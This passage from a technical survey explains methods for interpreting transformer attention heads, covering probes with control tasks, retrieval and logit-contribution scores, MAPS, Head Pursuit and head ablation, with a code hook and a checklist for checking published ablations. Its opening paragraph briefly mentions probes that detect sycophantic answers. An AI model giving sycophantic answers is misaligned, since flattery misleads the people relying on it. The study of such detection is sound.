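The probes may also have had an easy task. The two dialogues that Genadi and colleagues print are identical up to the second answer, and the sycophantic answer contains an apology. A probe that reads activations from the second answer could succeed by detecting the apology. The high accuracy in early layers would fit this explanation.

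Probing every head can also show that no single head holds much of the information. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a small neural network on each of the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict the gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and whether that answer was right. No head accounted for more than 10% of the variation in this gap, and only 82 accounted for more than 5%.

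### Control tasks

A probe can score well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The main task was to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same in every context. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing the tag for each word.

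They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorize random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, was the most popular way to do this but didn't help here.

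Two parts of a model can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorize.

A random tag depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also contains its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy therefore can't be attributed to the probe alone. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags and looked unselective, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This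 count reflects both how hard the labels are to learn and the final accuracy.

Control tasks remain useful for catching probes that ignore their input. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes on the residual stream of six models to name the colour of an object, and counted an answer as right if the colour was among the probe's ten best guesses. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by always listing the common ones. Probes scored about as well on the control as on the real task in all six models. In one Llama model, the scores were 0.882 on the control and 0.824 on the real task. Adding a task vector to the activations could still make most of the models do the task, so failing to decode information is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

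A probe on a single head needs a control that suits the cue. Suppose a probe reads a head's output at an adjective and predicts whether "not" came before it. A researcher can give each adjective a random label to measure how well the probe can memorize adjectives. Random labels for the cue word wouldn't work, because there is only one cue word. The researcher can also test the probe on adjectives absent from its training data, which it can't have memorized. Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is readable in the original prompts. Quirke found that readable information in a head may not transfer to a new prompt.

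### Weighting attention by the size of what the head writes

A simpler measure needs no training. A head's output is a sum with one term for each source position, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of each term:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues use a similar measure based on the length of the value vector. Including $W_O$ in the calculation gives the length of what the head adds to the residual stream from each word. In the toy head's example, "not very good", these lengths are 2.82 for "not", 0.09 for "very" and 0.49 for "good". "Not" receives 67% of the attention but accounts for 83% of the total length.

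Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The two measures differed most on the separator tokens, which receive much of BERT's attention. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its $f(x)$ tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The heads therefore took little from the separators, which supports Clark and colleagues' "no-op" explanation.

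BERT also treated common words this way. Rarer words tended to have a longer $f(x)$ (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). A map of attention weights therefore tends to overstate the role of common words.

A vector's length doesn't show its direction, so reversing the signs in the toy head's $W_O$ leaves all three lengths the same. Terms from different positions can also cancel, so a head can have several long terms and a short output.

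### Retrieval heads and literal copying

Researchers can measure whether a head helps with a particular answer by comparing its behaviour with the token the model produces. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, did this for models that look up facts in long documents. They inserted a sentence, the needle, into unrelated text and asked the model a question about the needle. One needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

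A head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold when the model generates it. The position with the head's highest attention weight must lie inside the needle, and the token there must be the one the model is generating. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which this happens:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

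If a head copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle, it scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and classified heads with an average above 0.1 as retrieval heads. About 3–6% of heads qualified, while 45–73% scored zero. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so further training mostly preserved these heads.

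Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. The affected model still wrote fluently but invented an answer, such as going to the beach. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when Mistral-7B answered knowledge and mathematics questions directly, but performance fell considerably when it wrote out its reasoning, which requires looking back at the question.

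*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still selects heads with this score. But it can only find heads that attend to the exact token being generated. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

### Contribution to the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a score for these missing heads, called LOCOS. It uses the direction of what a head writes. A model scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying the final residual stream by a vector for that token, $u_y$. Multiplying a head's term for one source position by the same vector gives that position's logit contribution:

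$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_y$$

This is large only if the head attends to the position and writes something that raises the answer's score. Gema and colleagues illustrate it with invented numbers for two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki".

| | Attention weight on "Eiffel Tower" | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

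An attention-based method would select head A, although head A's output doesn't help produce the answer. LOCOS would select head B. Head B can write a name while attending to "Eiffel Tower" because the vector at that position may already contain information from other words in the sentence.

Some heads raise the score of a token wherever they attend, for example because the token is common. To remove this effect, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the score for one generated answer token is

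$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the needle's length. The final score is the average over all correct answer tokens in trials where the model's answer was mostly right.

In another invented example from the paper, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, which scales down to 0.23 for 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. This head takes more from each needle token than from each other token, but more than nine tenths of its total contribution comes from outside the needle, which the score doesn't show.

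### Testing the heads that LOCOS selects

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on six models with NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require understanding the needle instead of matching its words. The copying score barely works on this benchmark, where the top head's score fell to 0.03 from 0.97 on the literal needle test.

They then disabled the highest-ranked heads by fixing each head's query at an average value, so that the query directing its attention no longer changed with the input. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials. ROUGE-L measures how much of the right answer appears in the model's output.

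| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| At random (range for 5 to 50 heads) | 0.358–0.402 |
| Copying score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score, measured on literal needles | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The paper's main comparison is between 0.000 and 0.292, the best result of an earlier method. The attention-only row is more informative. It uses the same contrast between the needle and other text, but replaces $\phi$ with the attention weight. This accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying score, and including what the head writes accounts for the rest.

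The benefit of including the written output is less consistent across models. It also helped on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better, reducing ROUGE-L to 0.118 after 20 heads, while LOCOS reduced it only to 0.369. Gema and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of including the output is reliability, which fairly describes these results.

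With these heads disabled, the models could still add two numbers and recall facts such as which country Paris belongs to. But these questions are very short, so they don't show whether the models could still handle long texts. The literal needle test is a better comparison, and disabling the same heads also lowered performance there in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. LOCOS therefore seems to find heads for both kinds of retrieval.

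Disabling the heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS caused the largest drop in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the copying score caused a larger drop in both Gemma models and OLMo.

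### Two problems with logit contribution

One objection is that the test is circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the score of the right answer, so disabling them should lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To answer this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. The resulting ROUGE-L was close to the score with random heads disabled.

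This control is weaker than it looks because a head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the right answer's score, as the paper's derivation shows. There is no reason to expect removing such a head to hurt performance. A better control would use only heads that raise the right answer's score by attending to text outside the needle, and would match their total contribution to that of the selected heads.

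Logit contribution also measures only a head's direct effect on the output, and misses how later heads and feed-forward layers may amplify, cancel or transform what the head writes. An early head can be essential and still score near zero because its output only becomes useful after further processing. One example is the previous-token head that supports an induction head.

This assumption favours late layers, and in Qwen3-8B the highest LOCOS scores were in layers 29–34 of 36. Gema and colleagues checked for this bias with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how later layers will change a vector. On Gemma-3-27B, most of the high scores stayed in late layers, but two heads in layer 11 that LOCOS had missed also scored highly. The tuned lens only partly explained the reversal on that model. It helped when many heads were disabled, but disabling its highest-ranked heads did less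 damage than disabling those ranked highest by ordinary LOCOS. A linear map also can't capture most of what feed-forward layers do.

Activation patching, which does include the effects of later layers, also placed the most important heads mostly in late layers in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were among LOCOS's top ten. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend treating the selected heads as important collectively. A high LOCOS score alone does not show that an individual head is necessary.

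### Recognizing the labels and choosing among them

When a task has a fixed set of answers, logit contribution can also fail to distinguish a head that helps choose the right answer from one that raises every possible answer. Suppose a prompt gives several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and asks for the label of another review. A head that raises the logits of both labels by the same amount contributes to the right answer, but doesn't help the model choose it.

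Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate these functions with two scores. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The task-learning score measures how much the head favours the right label over the wrong ones, divided by the recognition score:

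$$\text{TR} = \lVert P h \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } h \cdot (u_{y} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P h \rVert}$$

$P$ projects onto the space of the labels and $y$ is the right label. In a toy model, let "positive" have the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" $(0, 1, 0)$, with "positive" the right answer:

| Head output | Contribution to "positive" | TR | TL |
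|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5, 2) | 1 | 1.12 | 1.34 |

Logit contribution ranks the first head higher, but only the second favours the right label.

The recognition score is a length, so a head that suppresses both labels scores as high as one that promotes them. The learning score ignores the size of the output, so an output of $(0.01, -0.01, 0)$ gets 1.41, the highest possible value here, though it would barely affect the answer. Heads selected using these scores therefore need testing.

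Yang, Cho and Inoue removed from Llama3-8B the 3% of heads that ranked highest on each score and averaged the results over seven datasets. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

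They also changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example reviews, so that nothing linked a review to its label, removing the learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had much less effect than before. These results support the distinction more strongly than removal alone, because each change mainly affected the heads it was expected to affect.

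Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. This suggests that in such prompts induction heads mainly help the model recognize the possible labels.

### Reading a head from its weights

All the measures so far require running the model on some text, and a head may do something else on other text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this with a method called MAPS, which uses only the weights. They multiply a head's OV matrix by the model's input and output vectors for every token:

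$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

$E$ has one row for each token's embedding, and $U$ has one column for each token's output vector. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" shows how strongly the head would raise "Paris" if it attended to the bare embedding of "France". The test for a relation such as country to capital counts how often, across a list of pairs, the second token is among the $k$ highest in the first token's row. $k$ is usually 10, or 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head that succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs counts as implementing the relation.

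Wang and colleagues used a similar test to check that name movers copy names. MAPS extends the test to 20 relations and every head in six models. In GPT-2 small, it identified the known name movers and 25 other heads that perform similar operations. Between 20% and 36% of the heads with an identified function suppressed the related token in at least one relation.

The scores agreed fairly well with what heads wrote on actual text. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. For finding a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when a head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. Removing heads from Pythia 12B showed how specific they were:

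| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The result for capitals is very specific to that task, while the heads for comparatives also matter for other tasks. These tests removed up to 150 heads at a time, about a tenth of the model's total, so they don't show that any one head is necessary.

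MAPS ignores the QK circuit, so it shows what a head would write but not when the head would attend to the relevant token. It can describe only relations between single tokens. It also works less well in early layers, which may not yet represent information in terms of output words.

Elhelo and Geva also used MAPS without choosing a relation in advance. They listed the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that extends periods of time, from day to month and month to year. In a comparison with human readers, GPT-4o was right in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present.

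### Ranking heads by topic

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, rank heads by how much of their output concerns a topic, such as countries or colours. They list words for the topic and take the model's output vector for each word. They then record a head's outputs on many texts and find the word vector that best matches those outputs overall. They subtract what that vector explains, find the best match for the remainder, and refit the outputs using all the chosen vectors together. They repeat this process, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen vectors explain.

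The method also describes each head when the list is the full vocabulary. In Mistral-7B, the top words for head L25.H14 were December, July, April, October and February.

To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the selected heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the heads in Mistral-7B, clearly reduced its performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country and had a smaller effect on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit contribution to country names reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

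The edits also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Reversing 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of topic words by more than 60%.

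These experiments show that the heads can control a topic, but they overstate how much the model relies on those heads. Removing a head subtracts its output $h$ from the residual stream, whereas reversing its sign subtracts $2h$. The reversal removes the head's contribution and adds an equal one in the opposite direction. The ranking of heads also depends on the word list, and Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete list can cause the wrong heads to rank highly.

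### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the head's output distinguish inputs with different cues? | Linear probe | Control task, and words absent from training |
| How much does the head take from each position? | Attention weighted by output length | Whether large terms cancel out |
| Does the head copy exact words from the text? | Retrieval score | Whether the question requires literal copying |
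| Does the head push towards a particular answer? | Logit contribution | Comparison with other text, and with attention alone |
| Does the head recognize the possible labels or choose between them? | Task-recognition and task-learning scores | Direction and size of the output |
| What could the head do on text not yet tested? | MAPS | Whether it attends to the relevant tokens in practice |
| Which heads write about a topic? | Head Pursuit | A second word list, and random heads from the same layers |

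The choice of method also depends on the head's layer. For a head near the output, logit contribution is usually the best starting point because few later layers can change what the head writes. For a head in an early layer, a probe is safer because it doesn't require the output to resemble any word.

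## Removing one head and measuring the damage

Probes and logit contributions describe a head in an intact model. To find out whether the model depends on the head, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model does:

$$\Delta_h = \text{score of the intact model} - \text{score without head } h$$

In head ablation, a researcher chooses inputs and a score, then runs the intact model. The researcher runs the model again on the same inputs with one head's output overwritten at every position, and subtracts one score from the other. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs over the data, which a computer without a graphics card can finish in minutes. The result can depend on what replaces the head's output, where in the code the replacement happens and which score the researcher uses.

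### What to put in the head's place

A head's output on an input $x$ has two parts, its average over some set of reference texts and its deviation from that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the second.

| Method | Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
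| Zero ablation | 0 | Later layers treat zero as "no signal" |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | The average is a normal value that says nothing about this input |
| Resample ablation | $h(x')$, from another random text | Later layers can cope with a signal from the wrong text |

Suppose a head lowers a "favourable" number by 2, but only in sentences with a negation. It also adds 5 to a second number in every sentence, and later layers depend on that 5. The head's output is therefore (−2, 5) on negated sentences and (0, 5) on others. Half the reference sentences contain a negation. On a negated sentence, zero ablation replaces the output with (0, 0). Mean ablation replaces it with (−1, 5), although the head never outputs −1. Resample ablation gives (−2, 5) or (0, 5) with equal chance. Only zero ablation removes the 5, so it can damage the model even on sentences without a negation.

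The result also depends on the reference texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across those texts. If every reference sentence contained a negation, the average would be (−2, 5), and mean ablation would leave the negation signal in place.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement gives later layers a misleading signal, either because it resembles the signal for a different input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of what those layers receive. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the head's output with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. No other replacement that does not depend on the input can do less damage on average,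 so any extra damage from the three standard methods must come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's heads and feed-forward blocks, using the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. So at least for typical components, many of which matter little to this task, most of the damage the standard methods measure comes from spoofing.

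The rankings also differed. Li and Janson compared each one with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. Zero ablation is the easiest method to run, but a ranking based on it alone needs to be checked with a second method.

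### Where to intervene

GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one list of 768 numbers, with 64 from each head. It then multiplies this list by the output matrix to get another 768 numbers, each of which mixes the outputs of all twelve heads.

In a toy layer with two heads, head 1 produces the number 1 and head 2 produces the number 2. The output matrix has the row $(1, 3)$ for head 1 and $(2, -1)$ for head 2, so the layer's output is $(5, 1)$. Removing head 1 should leave $(4, -2)$. Setting the first entry of the layer's output to zero gives $(0, 1)$ instead, which removes part of head 2's contribution and keeps most of head 1's. The code raises no error because the list has the same length before and after multiplication by the output matrix.

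In the standard Hugging Face version of GPT-2, the output projection is called `c_proj`. This code removes head 1 of layer 5, counting from zero:

```python
def zero_head(h, width=64):
    def hook(module, inputs):
        r = inputs[0].clone()
        r[..., h * width:(h + 1) * width] = 0
        return (r,)
    return hook

projection = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj
handle = projection.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head(1))
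# run the model, then restore it:
handle.remove()
```

The same edit also isolates one head under grouped-query attention.

Juli Huang found the wrong version in existing code and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026). In the copying task she used, GPT-2 small received four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads by both methods. The damage scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common, so a researcher using the wrong version would have picked five heads more or less at random.

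Before the main experiment, Huang ran tests to confirm that the correct hook changed only the intended 64 numbers and that removing it restored the original output. Such tests are short enough to include in any ablation study.

### Why accuracy hides damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right, but none of the sums in a second task, adding two numbers up to 20. Accuracy on the sums was already 0%, so damage to the model couldn't lower it. Accuracy on the copying problems could fall, but only if the damage was large enough to change the model's top prediction.

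The table shows a toy model with two possible answers. In each row, removing a head lowers the right answer's lead over the wrong one by two logits.

| Lead before → after | Probability of the right answer | Fall in log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 8 | 0.99995 → 0.9997 | 0.0003 | Right → right |
| 3 → 1 | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.26 | Right → right |
| 1 → −1 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 1.00 | Right → wrong |
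| −5 → −7 | 0.007 → 0.001 | 1.99 | Wrong → wrong |

Log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, measured in nats) shows the damage in three rows, while accuracy shows it in only one. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test heads.

Log-probability has a ceiling too, as the first row shows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that it saturates once the model clearly favours the right answer, and they generally prefer the difference between the two logits. Saturation was not a problem in the copying task, where the average log-probability was −0.83 (a probability of about 0.44), so the scores could move substantially in either direction.

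### Held-out data and matched controls

Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on 100 copying problems, then measured the effect of removing them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

To judge this figure, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged the damage within each set in the same way. The mean over these sets was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets matched the layers of the selected heads, with four heads from the first two layers and one from the last, and averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412, so the p-value was 1/1,001, or about 0.001. These draws need almost no extra computation, because they reuse damage scores already measured for every head.

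| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between wrong and right method | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top-five heads in common | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, copying / sums | 99.5% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% |
| Damage to copying, selected heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Damage to copying, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying damage minus damage to sums, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
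| The same difference, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The comparison with random heads is a fairly weak test. If some heads reliably matter more than others, the top five will beat a random five on new data, whatever those heads do. The test can rule out that the top five were selected by luck, but it doesn't show that they have anything to do with copying.

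Huang therefore also measured the damage to the sums. In GPT-2 small, removing the selected heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt the sums. Removing random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large in nearly 8% of draws. Huang then committed to a single rerun with 500 problems per task, and the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. The heads matter for copying, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they matter specifically for copying.

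Three of the five heads are in layer 0, so they can't be induction heads, which need input from a head in an earlier layer. They might supply that input, or they might do something the model needs for all text.

DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers, gave a clearer result: removing its selected heads did hurt copying more than sums. But sums are a poor comparison task because neither model can add, so a fall in the log-probability of the right sum doesn't show the loss of a working skill. A better comparison would be a task that the model does about as well as copying. Huang also used only zero ablation and one split of the data, so the 0.412 nats may include some spoofing.

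### Restoring a head instead of removing it

Activation patching tests a head by copying its output from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Save the head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer. Here, "Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John".
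3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the head's clean output in place, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Mary".

With LD as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the share of the behaviour that the head restores is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run −1.5, the head restores 25%. Researchers call this direction denoising. The opposite direction, noising, puts the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, and is a form of ablation with a carefully chosen replacement. Both directions can only detect effects that depend on how the two prompts differ. Each prompt's answer is a name, so neither direction will pick out a head that raises the score of every name.

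Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring a head and noising it can give different pictures of its importance. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, restoring the head alone does not recover the completion, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising the head, however, breaks the completion. When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one recovers it, but removing one does no harm.

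The logit difference can also make a harmful patch look helpful. In the example with 3 and −3, a patch that broke the model and left both names equally likely would give a difference of 0, which would count as "50% restored". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the score of each answer separately.

The kind of corruption affects which heads stand out. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding random noise to the name's embedding, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measuring effects by probability, they detected one of GPT-2 small's three name movers with swapping and none with noise. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt the model, although this head normally helps by marking the repeated name; the noise seems to have disrupted its usual attention. They recommend swapping, which keeps the corrupted prompt close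 to ordinary text. Patching single heads still missed most of the name movers, so it doesn't replace a closer study of the circuit.

### How many heads a model can lose

The first systematic ablations came from research on making models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model. The encoder is the part that reads the source sentence. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from the full model's score of 36.05.

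Most layers also worked with a single head. The clear exception was the last layer that attends from the translation to the source sentence. Keeping only the best head in that layer lowered the translation score by more than 13 points.

That most heads are dispensable one at a time doesn't mean that the model can lose most of them together. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply after that. They chose the order of removal by a quick estimate of each head's importance,

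$$I_h = \text{average of } \left| h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial h(x)} \right|$$

which gave better results than ordering the heads by the damage from removing each one alone.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate before the output projection and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. An English–Russian model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. A model for film subtitles kept four and lost 0.25 BLEU.

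The surviving heads tended to have recognizable functions. Some attended to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Others followed a grammatical relation, such as verb to object, at least ten percentage points more accurately than a fixed offset would. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All these functions were still present when 17 heads of the subtitle model remained. Kadem and Zheng report in their survey that the heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important, the reverse of what Voita and colleagues found.

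Michel and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged when they removed heads, so their results concern what the trained model depends on. Voita and colleagues retrained the encoder while removing heads, and some of the remaining heads took on extra functions, so their results concern how few heads a model can work with.

In newer models, a single head can still be indispensable. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set head L1H29 of Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Average accuracy fell by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, and the model often repeated itself. Someone who had tested only mathematics might have called this a mathematics head. Removing five other heads together cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41 points and general accuracy by one point, which is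 much better evidence of a specialized function. The collapse after removing L1H29 may be partly spoofing, since later layers may rely on a constant signal that zero ablation removes.

### Why a head with a clear pattern may be dispensable

A head can attend to the right word and still do nothing that the task needs. It may copy very little information from that word, as when BERT's heads attend to separators, or it may write information that no later layer uses. Other heads may also supply the same information. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found that many of BERT's heads repeat the same few attention patterns, and that disabling some heads improved performance by up to 3.2 points. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, about one head per hidden feature was enough and the rest could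 be removed.

A head with a clear attention pattern can even work against the behaviour it seems to explain. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that its brackets nest properly. Strings such as "())(", which satisfy only the first rule, then showed which rule a model had learned. Models with heads whose attention tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule.

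Li and colleagues then forced the heads to attend evenly to all earlier tokens, which removes the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the head in place. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with one type of error-tracking head but rose in models with another. In the second group, the attention pattern had therefore been hindering the rule it predicted.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A head may matter only for unusual inputs, so an ablation that does no damage on ordinary test data is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

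### Checking a published ablation

1. Find the line of code that removes the head. It should act before the output projection, and a test should confirm that no other head's output changes.
2. Check what replaced the output. If the answer is zero, look for a second method. If it is an average, look for a description of the reference texts.
3. Look up the intact model's score. Near 0% or 100% accuracy, the study needs log-probability or a logit difference as well.
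4. Make sure that the researchers chose the heads on one set of examples and measured the damage on another.
5. Compare the damage with that from many random sets of equally many heads, including sets from the same layers.
6. For a claim that a head serves one task, look for damage to other tasks that the intact model can do about equally well. A large p-value here means that the study hasn't shown specificity, not that the head is general.
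7. If removing the head did no harm, ask whether the same set-up detects a head already known to matter, and whether the test included rare or difficult inputs.
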